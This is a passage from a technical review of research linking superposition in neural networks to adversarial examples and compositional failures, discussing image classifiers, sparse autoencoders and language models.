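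Second Look Research released 80 vision transformers, including five for each layer width on CIFAR-10, so that others can repeat the geometric measurements. Their clean accuracies are close to the original ones, with 54.0% at two dimensions and 89.9% at ten. Another set was trained adversarially, and its networks with a two-dimensional layer reached 78.4% clean accuracy. Two dimensions can therefore separate the ten classes much better than they did in the ordinary networks. Second Look Research suggests that the ordinary networks underfit, but reports the improvement only as an observation. The narrowest networks in the comparison thus differed from the others in how well they had learned the task, as well as in how much their classes overlapped.

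### What arranges the classes in an image network?

Each CIFAR-10 image has a single label, so the network cannot arrange the classes by how often they occur together. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that it arranges them by similarity, and that classes it tends to confuse, such as cats and dogs, end up close together. Separately trained networks had difficulty with the same pairs and reached similar arrangements. In the 2025 experiments, attacks also transferred more often as the layer narrowed and allowed fewer arrangements.

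They tested this suggestion with a network pretrained on millions of other images. After further training on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was near 100%, so there were almost no confusions between classes to guide their arrangement. The classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random between runs. If shared geometry in the final layer explains transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these networks. A high transfer rate would mean that the networks share some other weakness, perhaps in earlier layers.

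### Superposition or low rank?

All of this might be explained without overlapping features. Any change to the input must pass through the layer's d dimensions, which confines the attack to a d-dimensional subspace. This restriction, known as low rank, may be enough to cause the vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues reply that rank determines which subspace an attack can use but leaves open which attack works best within it. They compare two networks with three classes in two dimensions. In both, class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). Class 3 lies midway between them at (1, 1)/√2 in the first network, and at (1, −1)/√2 in the second. The networks have the same rank and the same subspace. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the entry of g for class 3 is

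v₃ · (v₂ − v₁) = 0 in the first network and −√2 in the second

The attacker therefore leaves the evidence for class 3 alone in one network and reduces it sharply in the other. Starting from evidence of 1 for class 1, the attacker needs a change of length 0.71 to make the scores of classes 1 and 2 equal in the first network, but only 0.50 in the second.

The reply shows that rank alone cannot predict the shape of an attack. The transfer experiments support this conclusion, because networks with the same number of classes and dimensions shared almost all their attacks or almost none, depending on the arrangement.

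The superposition account is less successful at explaining why the networks are vulnerable at all. Lowering the rank below the number of classes always creates overlap, so the experiments that narrow the layer cannot show whether low rank or superposition causes the fall in robust accuracy. Varying weight decay may not separate the two either, since weight decay can also reduce the number of dimensions that a network effectively uses. In this setting, low rank and superposition are largely two descriptions of the same constraint, though the superposition account also describes how the classes share the available dimensions.

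### From classes to sparse features

Each of these directions represents a class, and an image has only one correct class, so at most one direction should be strongly active at a time. But the hypothesis about rare combinations concerns layers in which several sparse features, such as fur, a window and a shadow, are present at once. The image experiments also had at most five classes per dimension and a linear readout, so they did not test whether a threshold protects a layer from interference until too many features are active at once.

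The attacks in these experiments make diffuse changes to the input. In the six-class example, the evidence for any class other than A never exceeds 0.167, so no second class is clearly present. The results are good evidence that overlapping readouts can amplify such changes, but the experiments do not test inputs that clearly show several familiar features in an unfamiliar combination.

In an appendix to the ICML version, Stevinson and colleagues took a first step towards studying inner features. They applied existing SAEs with 49,152 features to the 768-dimensional activation vectors of the image half of a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions. They collected 10,000 images that the model classified correctly, along with successfully attacked versions in which no pixel had changed by more than about five brightness steps.

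They first checked whether the SAEs preserve the attack. If the attack worked only through the part of the activation vector that an SAE fails to capture, replacing the vector with the SAE's reconstruction would restore the right answer. At the three earlier layers they tested, the replacement restored the right answer for no more than 2% of the attacked images and lost it for only 1% of the clean ones. At the final layer, it restored the right answer for 11% of the attacked images but lost it for 14% of the clean ones. The SAE's features therefore capture most of the damage.

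This result does not show how the features became active. The attack might have activated the features of the wrong class directly through the pixels, or interference in earlier layers might have activated them.

Stevinson and colleagues then compared original, attacked and randomly altered images by how many features were active, how strongly they were active, and how much the sets of active features overlapped. They describe these comparisons as exploratory and draw no conclusion about whether attacks bring together features that rarely occur together. To find out, one would need to count how often each pair of features is active together in ordinary images, then check whether attacked images contain more of the rare pairs than randomly altered images with the same number of active features.

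## Trained image networks and rival explanations of adversarial examples

Gorton and Lewis also counted active SAE features, but in versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared clean images with images attacked by one-step FGSM and many-step PGD. The table gives the average number of active features over 100,000 images of each kind.

| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
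|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Under PGD, the last stage had 2.8 times as many active features as on clean images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps can better exploit the interference that builds up from layer to layer.

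### What does a higher count mean?

These counts are evidence of crowding rather than rare co-activation. A set of 126 active features contains 7,875 pairs and a set of 351 contains 61,425, so an attacked image would contain more unfamiliar pairs even if the attack added features at random.

The FGSM result is harder to interpret because Gorton and Lewis give neither the budget nor the success rate of these attacks. If FGSM usually changed the network's answer, the network can fail without any crowding in the last stage. If the attacks usually failed, the low count is what we would expect under the interference account. PGD also keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, so some of the extra features may be a result of an extreme wrong answer rather than its cause. Counting features at the step where the answer first changes would help to distinguish cause from result.

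The SAE may also represent attacked images inaccurately. It learns directions that fit ordinary activation vectors, and an attack can move a vector in a direction it has not learned. The SAE may then approximate that direction with a sum of many learned ones. Lengthening a vector can also increase the number of active features, even if the features' relative strengths stay the same. If a feature has a readout of 0.3 and the SAE's threshold is 0.4, the feature is inactive, but doubling the vector raises the readout to 0.6 and activates it.

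The count also includes weakly active features, which interfere less than strongly active ones. With random directions in 512 dimensions, 126 features of activation 1 would disturb a typical readout by about 0.5. That equals the threshold in the earlier example, so ordinary photographs would already cause many false signals. Most of the 126 features are therefore probably weak, or they are not all in the same activation vector. ResNet-18 has a separate vector for each position in the image, and Gorton and Lewis do not state whether they counted features per position or per image. They also give the last stage 2,048 dimensions, which is the width of ResNet-50, while the standard ResNet-18 has 512.

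### Robust networks are easier to reconstruct

Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they used the reconstruction error of an SAE as a proxy. They compared an ordinary network with three that were adversarially trained against perturbations of length 1, 3 and 5. For this comparison they used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features for each vector. With k set to 8, 16 or 32, the more robust networks consistently had lower reconstruction error.

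Gorton and Lewis argue that a network with more superposition is harder for an SAE to reconstruct, because it has more features to learn, more of them are active at once, and their overlaps make them easier to confuse. They add that they cannot think of any change in the network, other than a reduction in superposition, that would lower the error.

One possible explanation is that the activations of robust networks vary in fewer ways. Suppose that all of a network's activation vectors lie in an eight-dimensional subspace. An SAE could learn eight perpendicular directions and their opposites, and reconstruct every vector exactly with at most eight active features. This would work whether the network stored eight perpendicular features in that subspace or hundreds of overlapping ones, so the error could be low even when superposition was high.

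Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images, so a robust network may well discard detail. Discarding detail could reduce superposition, as Gorton and Lewis believe, or it could reduce the number of dimensions the network uses. Measuring the number of dimensions used alongside the reconstruction error would show which explanation fits better.

### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues developed a different proxy, based on how evenly a network uses its SAE features. They train an SAE to minimise its squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the total activation of its features. Because the penalty charges for every unit of activation, they treat activation as a budget and calculate each feature's share of it. If zᵢₛ is the activation of SAE feature i on sample s, the share is

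pᵢ = Σₛ zᵢₛ / Σⱼ Σₛ zⱼₛ

The shares add up to 1, so one can calculate their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The effective number of features, F, is the exponential of the entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H

If m features have equal shares, each share is 1/m, the entropy is ln m, and F is m. If two features have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, F is only 1.38, because the network hardly uses the second one. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They divide F by the layer's width d, and a ratio above 1 indicates superposition. Five equally used features in two dimensions, as in the pentagon, give a ratio of 2.5.

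In a test on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five dimensions, the measure calculated from sparse autoencoder activations had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the models' weights.

However, F does not depend on the angles between features. Bereska and colleagues note that a network might have 1,000 interpretable features but an F of only 50, if most of them are rarely active. In a layer with 100 dimensions, the ratio of F to dimensions would be 0.5, which indicates no superposition, yet 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions must overlap. F gives little weight to rare features, although these are the ones that networks can store in overlapping directions with the least interference. F also does not depend on which features are active together, so it would be the same whether two features always or never occurred together, provided that their shares stayed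 the same.

### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition, using networks that ranged from a single hidden layer to ResNet-18. They varied task difficulty by using two, three, five or ten classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images, which are harder to classify). They varied capacity by using 8 to 512 hidden units or 8 to 64 convolutional filters, and by scaling ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, from a quarter of its usual width to double. For each setting, they measured how F changed as they trained against stronger PGD attacks.

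Adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value in networks trained on two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in those trained on ten, especially in early layers. Bereska and colleagues coded the numbers of classes as difficulty levels 1 to 4 and fitted a line to the relative change in F per unit of attack budget. Each extra level lowered this rate by 0.745 (standard error 0.122), which amounts to about 22% of the original F at 0.3, their largest budget for the digits.

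More capacity had the reverse effect. Networks with eight hidden units or filters lost features at every level of difficulty, but networks with 512 units or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The rise in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the abundance regime, the task is easy relative to the network's capacity, and adversarial training adds features that may help to defend the network. In the scarcity regime, capacity is tight, and the network keeps fewer features. Some results don't fit this pattern. For example, with three classes, F often rose under weak adversarial training and fell under strong training, and they have no explanation for this.

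These results contradict the claim that adversarial training always lowers superposition, at least as F measures it. The abstract also presents them as contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. This does not follow, because an attacker exploits overlaps between features, which F does not measure. A robust network could store more features in a safer arrangement, as the toy models with opposite pairs did. It could also become more robust for another reason while its features interfered as much as before. Bereska and colleagues leave the causal connection to future work.

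The abundance regime may not involve superposition. The changes in F are relative to its value before adversarial training, so a doubling could take a layer from 0.2 effective features per dimension to 0.4, which is still less than one. A layer with 512 units that only has to tell two digits apart has plenty of room for new features at right angles to the old ones. The interference account predicts that robust training will weaken harmful overlaps, and a network with spare dimensions can do that without losing any features.

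Part of the rise might also come from the SAEs. If adversarial training doubled every activation in a layer, the SAE's squared error would quadruple but its penalty would only double, so the penalty would have half as much influence. In another test, Bereska and colleagues found that with a weak penalty, the feature count kept growing as they enlarged the SAE. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations before training its SAEs because they noticed that networks trained against different attack sizes had slightly different activation statistics, but Bereska and colleagues don't mention doing this.

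### Do the two studies measure the same thing?

Both studies examined ResNet-18 and seem to disagree about how adversarial training affects its deep layers, but their measures can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. Suppose that every image activates eight features in network A, drawn evenly from a pool of 1,000, while every image activates the same 50 features in network B, at varying strengths. A TopK SAE with k = 8 could reconstruct A's activations almost perfectly but would have to leave out most of B's. Judged by reconstruction error, A would therefore seem to have less superposition. But A would seem to have more when judged by the effective count, which would be about 1,000 for A and at most 50 for B.

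Reconstruction error at a fixed k depends mainly on how many features each image needs, while F depends on how many the whole dataset uses. Adversarial training could reduce the number each image needs and increase the number the dataset uses, and then both studies would be right. The studies also used different images and adversarial training methods, so this remains a conjecture until someone applies both measures to the same networks.

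Neither study varied superposition in a trained network to see whether robustness changed, so their results leave open explanations of adversarial examples that do not involve superposition.

### Brittle patterns in the data

The best-known rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the right label but can be erased or reversed by a tiny change. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps it predict the label, so it learns these patterns along with the ones people notice.

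They use "feature" more broadly than superposition researchers do, for any function f that assigns a number to an input. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

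A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, fur might be a robust feature of cats, and a faint texture that cameras happen to record in pictures of cats might be a non-robust one.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as some other class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, a picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels:

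| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked towards a fixed wrong class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network learned to recognise real cats from pictures of other things, so the small changes must have contained information about cats. In the last row, the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still learned something useful from the changes.

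The interference account does not obviously predict this result, but the two are compatible. In a linear classifier with overlapping, evenly spaced class directions, like the six classes around a circle, the best attack towards class t changes input value i in proportion to vᵢ · (w_t − w_y), where y is the original class. Averaged over random original classes, the change is proportional to vᵢ · w_t, which is the weight the network gives to input value i when it computes the score of class t. A new network that learned these average changes would therefore score ordinary inputs just as the first network did, overlaps included. Another network can learn to classify clean images from attacks that exploit interference. Gorton and Lewis offer a similar explanation in words, that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits.

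The formal definition of a non-robust feature does not separate the two accounts either. A readout that suffers from interference is useful on natural inputs, where the interference is small, but an attacker can reverse it, so it counts as a non-robust feature even if it represents something as ordinary as fur. Stevinson and colleagues make this connection explicitly, arguing that the same feature could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them. Elimadi also tried to join the two theories in a toy experiment, but its "non-robust" features were simply small ones.

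The accounts differ on the expected effect of changing the data or the network. If brittle patterns are the cause, removing them from the images should make a network more robust without any special training method, while giving the network more dimensions should not help much. If interference is the cause, extra dimensions should help even when the images stay the same.

Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until a robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. The new images kept mainly the patterns that the robust network used. A network trained on them without adversarial training was much more robust than one trained the same way on the original images.

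A replication found that this gain has limits. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured the accuracy of three such networks under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | Change of 3 brightness steps | Change of 8 brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, on robust-pattern images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
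| Adversarial, on original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had come back in the network trained on the edited images. They argue that the dataset alone does not determine the features, because the features also depend on how the network processes the images. This weakens the claim that brittleness is purely a property of the data, and means that interference may also contribute.

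*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) draws a related distinction between two kinds of non-robust features. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. Others respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to robust features. Interference could plausibly explain some features of the first kind, because the network's response to a meaningful property also depends on patterns that look unrelated to it. The second kind can arise without any overlap between directions, because an artefact that predicts the label is useful evidence in any network.

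### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Other networks seem to learn nothing from some adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such examples by attacking one ResNet-18 while requiring that ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, still classify them correctly. With changes of up to eight brightness steps per pixel, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. The standard PGD attack fooled its target 99.6% of the time and transferred 52.1% of the time.

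Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on the PGD examples reached 23.7% accuracy on ordinary test images, while one trained on the new examples reached 2.5%, which is below chance for ten classes. The second network had learned from the visible content instead, so it gave most test images the wrong label that their class had been given in training.

Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed that every adversarial example comes from a non-robust feature, and in their reply they accept that these examples are bugs. They also point out that the examples that don't transfer to other networks are the same ones that don't help a network learn to classify ordinary images, as their theory would suggest.

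Such bugs seem to be more common when the attack is weak. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each successful attack on a ResNet-50 changed the combined output of four other networks with the same design and training. A score of 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved. When the attacker could change each pixel by one brightness step, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1, so they hardly affected the other networks. The share was 40% at three steps, 15% at five, and 0.2% at eight. Weak attacks therefore often exploit the quirks of one network, while strong ones mostly change patterns that similar networks share.

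Interference could produce both attacks that transfer between networks and attacks that don't, since transfer between the small classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues depended on how similar their class directions were. Almost any transfer rate is compatible with some arrangement of features, so transfer is a weak test of the interference account. A better test would check whether similarity between the feature overlaps of two deep networks predicts which attacks transfer between them.

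Nakkiran also describes adversarial examples caused by fitting wrong labels, which the interference account does not predict. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10% of the images. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through 10,000 training images. When it was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel made it fail on almost all test images.

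The task requires only one feature, brightness, so it gives the network no obvious reason to use superposition. Nakkiran attributes the vulnerability to overfitting, because the network has to change its answer sharply between nearly identical images to fit the wrong labels. Removing the wrong labels or stopping training early would test this explanation, since neither should have an effect if the vulnerability comes from interference between task features. Overfitting could still cause interference if the network memorises the roughly 1,000 mislabelled images by giving them features of their own, and those features overlap. Nakkiran did not examine the network's internal directions, so this is only a possibility.

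### Small changes in many dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues credit Goodfellow and colleagues with another explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many small changes add up. This explanation requires neither brittle patterns nor overfitting. Suppose a classifier computes a single score w · x from n input values, and that w has length 1 and entries of equal magnitude. Changing every value by ε moves the score by ε√n if the signs are chosen to maximise the effect, but typically by only about ε if they are random. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the best choice of signs moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random choice.

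The linear account uses the same arithmetic as the diffuse attack on features in superposition, but sums over pixels instead of overlapping features. It predicts that a classifier becomes more vulnerable as its images gain pixels, even if it has only one feature and no interference. The interference account predicts that, for a fixed number of pixels, vulnerability also depends on the number of features per dimension.

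Experiments by Stevinson and colleagues on synthetic classifiers support the second prediction in at least one setting. Their main networks were linear at every width, yet attacks rarely succeeded unless the class directions overlapped, so linearity alone did not cause the errors. They see their account as a refinement of the linear explanation, because overlaps determine which directions are sensitive.

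A defence that removes small changes should work under either account, so its success does not show which is right. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) place a filter in front of a linear classifier. The filter keeps only a few components of each input, k out of n, which reduces the attack's effect on the output to roughly k/n of its original size. Keeping 50 components out of 1,000 would remove about 95% of the effect. A filter like this would also stop diffuse changes before they reached a layer with overlapping features.

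A more general argument from high-dimensional geometry is that almost any classifier that makes some errors must have errors close to most inputs. Suppose that inputs have 3,072 values drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and that a classifier errs on 1% of them. However the errors are arranged, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error. This is about 4% of the length of a typical input, which is about 55. The calculation uses nothing about the network except its error rate, so a network without superposition would be just as exposed unless it also made fewer errors.

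However, photographs are not random noise, and the distances between them may be very different. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that their edited training images made ordinary networks more robust. Those images had as many pixels as the originals, so the number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. The geometric argument is still compatible with the interference account, because it concerns how near the errors are, while interference concerns where they lie. The interference account also makes a more specific prediction than a general argument about distance can. In classifiers with a very narrow final layer, the overlaps between classes predicted the shape of successful attacks.

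### Has anyone measured how rare the combinations are?

No published study appears to have measured how often the feature combinations in adversarial inputs occur in training data. Stevinson and colleagues argue from the geometry that attacks use unnatural combinations, but they do not measure how rare those combinations are.

Researchers running such a study would have to decide which combinations to count, because almost any large enough combination is rare. For example, an SAE with eight features for each dimension of the last stage of ResNet-18 has 4,096 features. If 126 of them were active on a typical image, and all features were equally common and independent, each pair would appear together in about 1,200 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, each set of three in about 36, and each set of four in about one. Real features are far from equally common, so many sets of four would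 never appear.

Ordinary photographs outside the training set would therefore also contain many new sets of four features, so finding some in an attacked image would prove little. Counting rare pairs, as suggested earlier for the CLIP model, is more practical. The study would also have to check whether the rare pairs overlap with the features behind the wrong answer, since a new combination is harmless if its interference stays small. The most convincing test would be to remove one feature of a rare pair from the activation vector and check whether this restores the right answer more often than removing an equally active feature of a common pair.

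## Failures on new combinations of familiar features

A network can fail on an input even though its training data contained every part of that input many times. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalisation. For example, a model trained on texts about black dogs and white cats should also handle a black cat. These failures occur on inputs that no attacker has altered, so they are a natural place to look for errors caused by features that rarely activate together. Whether a new combination causes harmful interference depends on how training arranged the features. In real data, many features occur together so often that the network performs better when their representations overlap.

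### When interference helps

Most toy experiments on superposition use synthetic features that activate independently of one another. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used ordinary text instead. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding prepositions and other very common words. Each input marks every word as 1 if it appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 if it doesn't. They trained the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues on these inputs.

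When the layer was narrow, the model placed related words close together instead of spreading all the words as far apart as possible. The readout formula explains why. If "December" is usually present when "Christmas" is, a positive overlap between them produces constructive interference, which raises the output for "Christmas" on inputs where it should be high. The network can then store "Christmas" at less than full strength, because the words that usually appear with it supply the rest of the output.

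The extreme case is two features that always occur together. Suppose that they share a single dimension and that both have the same direction, with length 1/√2. The squared length of each is ½, and so is their inner product. When both have activation 1, the readout of each is

½ + ½ = 1

This is exactly right without a threshold. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas storing each feature separately at full strength would take 2.

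The same can happen with thousands of features. Suppose that the model has no ReLU and that the training data vary in only d independent ways. The best model then reconstructs every training input perfectly. If xᵢ is the value of feature i measured from its average, the interference in its readout is

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

which is precisely the part that the feature's own contribution leaves out. The squared weights add up to d, compared with about N if the model stores every feature at full strength. Weight decay therefore favours the cheaper arrangement, as does a very narrow layer.

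Real text fits this description only roughly, so the model still needs its threshold. The word "Beatles" is rare, so the model dedicates little capacity to it. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the model barely reconstructs it, but on ordinary passages the output explains more than half of the variance for that word. In 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. A negative bias stops those same words from triggering "Beatles" when it is absent.

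### When the usual company is missing

A network that relies on certain features occurring together should make errors when one appears without the others. This is an inference from the geometry, not a measured result, but Prieto and colleagues note that interference will align less well with the signal when correlations in the test data differ from those in the training data.

In the example of two features that always occur together in training, suppose that a test input contains only the first. The readout is ½ for both features, but it should be 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The network makes these errors even though it made none in training. The combination is unfamiliar because a feature is missing. Crowding and rare co-activation don't explain the errors, since the input has fewer active features than usual.

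Individual words in the text model show the first half of this problem. The output for "Christmas" is only about 0.2 when it is the only word present. The output for "mbar", a unit of air pressure, depends even more on other words, such as "barometric". Prieto and colleagues found that other words improved the reconstruction of "mbar" in every validation passage that contained it. They also found that the model could not reconstruct "mbar" in an unusual context.

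A simple calculation gives an idea of the largest possible effect. Take the model without a ReLU that reconstructs its training data perfectly, and assume that all features have the same variance. Now keep every feature as common as before but make them all independent. The share of the variance that the model fails to reconstruct rises from zero to

1 − d/N

With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the loss is 90%. No linear model of this width could do better on independent features, so the loss is due as much to having too few dimensions as to arranging the features poorly. A model with a ReLU might do much better if it were trained on independent features. Real changes in data are also milder, since Christmas will still appear mostly alongside December in a new collection of texts.

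Correlations might also increase overlap between unrelated groups of features. Wilkinson and Anley trained small models on three features in two dimensions and varied how reliably two of them occurred together. As the correlation rose, those two moved next to each other, and training favored keeping the third feature perpendicular to their average direction. They infer that the outermost members of two such groups may overlap more than independent features would. If so, an input that combines an unusual member of one group with an unusual member of another would be especially likely to cause an error.

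### A 3 and a 0 that become a 5

Wilkinson and Anley demonstrated an error caused by rare co-activation in a network that classifies MNIST digits. The network computes up to 128 features from the pixels, then splits into two branches. The first branch passes the features directly to a layer that scores the ten digits. The second compresses them into two dimensions with a matrix, expands them again using the matrix's transpose, a bias and a ReLU, and passes the result to the same scoring layer. With both branches trained together, accuracy on test images was 95.81% for the first branch and 94.34% for the second.

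On ordinary digits, the compression lowers accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. But the features for a 5 point in directions between those for a 3 and those for a 0. If features of a 3 and a 0 are active together, their sum points towards the 5, just as the sum of two corners of the pentagon points towards the corner between them.

To exploit this, Wilkinson and Anley drew an image by hand that combined parts of a 3 with parts of a 0, using only fully black and fully white pixels. It activated three features, two for a 3 and one for a 0. After the squeeze, four features for a 5 were active, and the branch with the squeeze classified the image as a 5. The other branch gave some support to a 3. An earlier attempt, which added together the images that most strongly activate one feature of each digit, had a similar result.

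The image is not a proper digit, so it has no correct label. However, the two branches received the same features and used the same scoring layer, so the squeeze must have caused their answers to differ. The features for a 5 were also inactive before the squeeze and active after it, which is direct evidence of interference. Few experiments on larger networks have such a clean comparison.

The compression is extreme, though. Nearly 40 of the 128 features were active at some point, which is almost 20 for each dimension. With ten digits arranged around a circle, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on average, so the sum of two digits that are not neighbours will often point towards a third. By contrast, in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, two perpendicular features of activation 1 would typically change the value read for a third, randomly directed feature by only about 0.04. Wilkinson and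 Anley also report two example images rather than a success rate.

### Overlap in larger models

Wilkinson and Anley trained reconstruction models with up to about 1,000 dimensions to find out whether wider layers leave enough overlap for such an attack. The features were independent, and each was active on 5% of inputs. For each feature, they found the other feature that overlapped with it most and calculated how far the angle between the two fell short of 90 degrees. As the models grew, the average shortfall levelled off at about 8 degrees (an overlap of about 0.14), then rose to about 12 degrees (an overlap of about 0.21) somewhere between 256 and 512 dimensions.

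Wilkinson and Anley have no compelling explanation for the rise, but a comparison with random directions suggests one. They gave each model 9 features per dimension plus another 20. An equal number of random directions would have an average shortfall of about 9 degrees in 512 dimensions and about 7 degrees in 1,000. By this measure, the larger models therefore arranged their features worse than chance, possibly because training had not yet found a good arrangement. If so, the rise does not show that overlap has to grow with width.

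They also measured overlaps in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, using the directions of a published SAE with about 65,000 features. On average, a feature had an overlap of 0.49 with its closest neighbour and 0.25 with its 27th closest. So if four of those 27 neighbours were active with activation 1, they would typically raise the feature's readout by at least 1, as much as if the feature itself were active with activation 1.

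These overlaps are much larger than superposition requires. The layers of Gemma 2 models have at least 2,304 dimensions. Among 65,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, each direction's largest overlap with another would average about 0.09. Much of the measured overlap therefore probably comes from features with related meanings, or from the SAE splitting one feature into several. Wilkinson and Anley also say that more work is needed to separate the overlap due to related meanings from the overlap due to packing unrelated features together.

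The attack needs neighbours that have no obvious connection to the target feature and seldom occur together. If the closest neighbours of "Christmas" are "December", "holiday" and "gift", an input that activates all three is a familiar combination, and it is reasonable for "Christmas" to respond somewhat. The average overlaps do not show how many features have neighbours suitable for the attack.

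### Predicting which combinations fail

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested whether overlap can predict which combinations a language model will get wrong before anyone has tried them. They estimate a direction, or several, for each concept in a question and then calculate its compositional interference:

CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)|

For each of the n directions, the formula adds up the sizes of that direction's overlaps with the others. CI is the largest of these sums divided by n. For two concepts with one direction each, CI is half the absolute cosine between the two directions.

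Lu and colleagues argue from compressed sensing that larger overlaps make features harder to recover when the activation vector contains noise. The case of two features shows how. Suppose that a decoder already knows which two features are active and only has to find their strengths. If their directions have length 1 and a cosine of c, noise of length η can change the recovered strengths by as much as

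η / √(1 − |c|)

The error is at most η when the two feature directions are at right angles, but it can exceed 3η when their cosine is 0.9, because a small increase in one feature then looks almost the same to the decoder as a small increase in the other.

CI covers only part of the interference in the earlier examples. It measures overlap among the concepts in the question, so it does not directly measure whether they will activate an absent concept, as the 3 and the 0 activated the 5. It also ignores the sign of each overlap, although a positive overlap strengthens the other concept's readout and a negative one weakens it.

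The first test used SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", which a model must translate into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with 8, 12, 32 or 64 dimensions. Each training set had 100,000 examples, drawn from between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. The models then had to translate commands that were not in their training data.

Within each model that had an accuracy between 20% and 99%, commands with higher CI generally had lower accuracy. In these models, CI ranked commands by difficulty significantly better than a random order did. Lu and colleagues limit their conclusion to this range, which covers a little over half of the 24 models they trained, because the other models got almost everything wrong or almost everything right.

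The second test used questions that require two steps, such as "When was the author of *1984* born?" The language model has to identify George Orwell and then recall his birth year. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. They estimated each step's direction from the activation vector at the last token of the corresponding one-step question.

For Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, they sorted the questions into bins by CI and found a correlation of −0.855 between a bin's CI and its accuracy. Across individual questions, the correlation was only −0.210, which means that CI accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether the model answers a question correctly. The correlation across bins is stronger because averaging over a bin removes most of the other reasons why one question is harder than another. Lu and colleagues report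 similar patterns in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

In the third test, Lu and colleagues asked the model for the same facts in different languages. They took each fact's direction from the English question. For each language, they used a set of perpendicular directions that captured most of the variation in the model's activations on ordinary text in that language. CI measures how strongly the fact's English direction overlaps with the other language's directions, without using the translated question.

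They evaluated the predictions with the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Suppose that one flags the questions with the highest CI as likely failures. Precision is the share of flagged questions that the model really gets wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that are flagged. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from zero to one. A random ranking scores about the same as the overall failure rate, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

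| Language | Failure rate | PR-AUC | Correlation of CI with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.22 | 0.42 | −0.288 |
| Russian | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.125 |
| Spanish | 0.33 | 0.51 | −0.261 |
| French | 0.35 | 0.49 | −0.126 |
| Hungarian | 0.54 | 0.66 | −0.186 |
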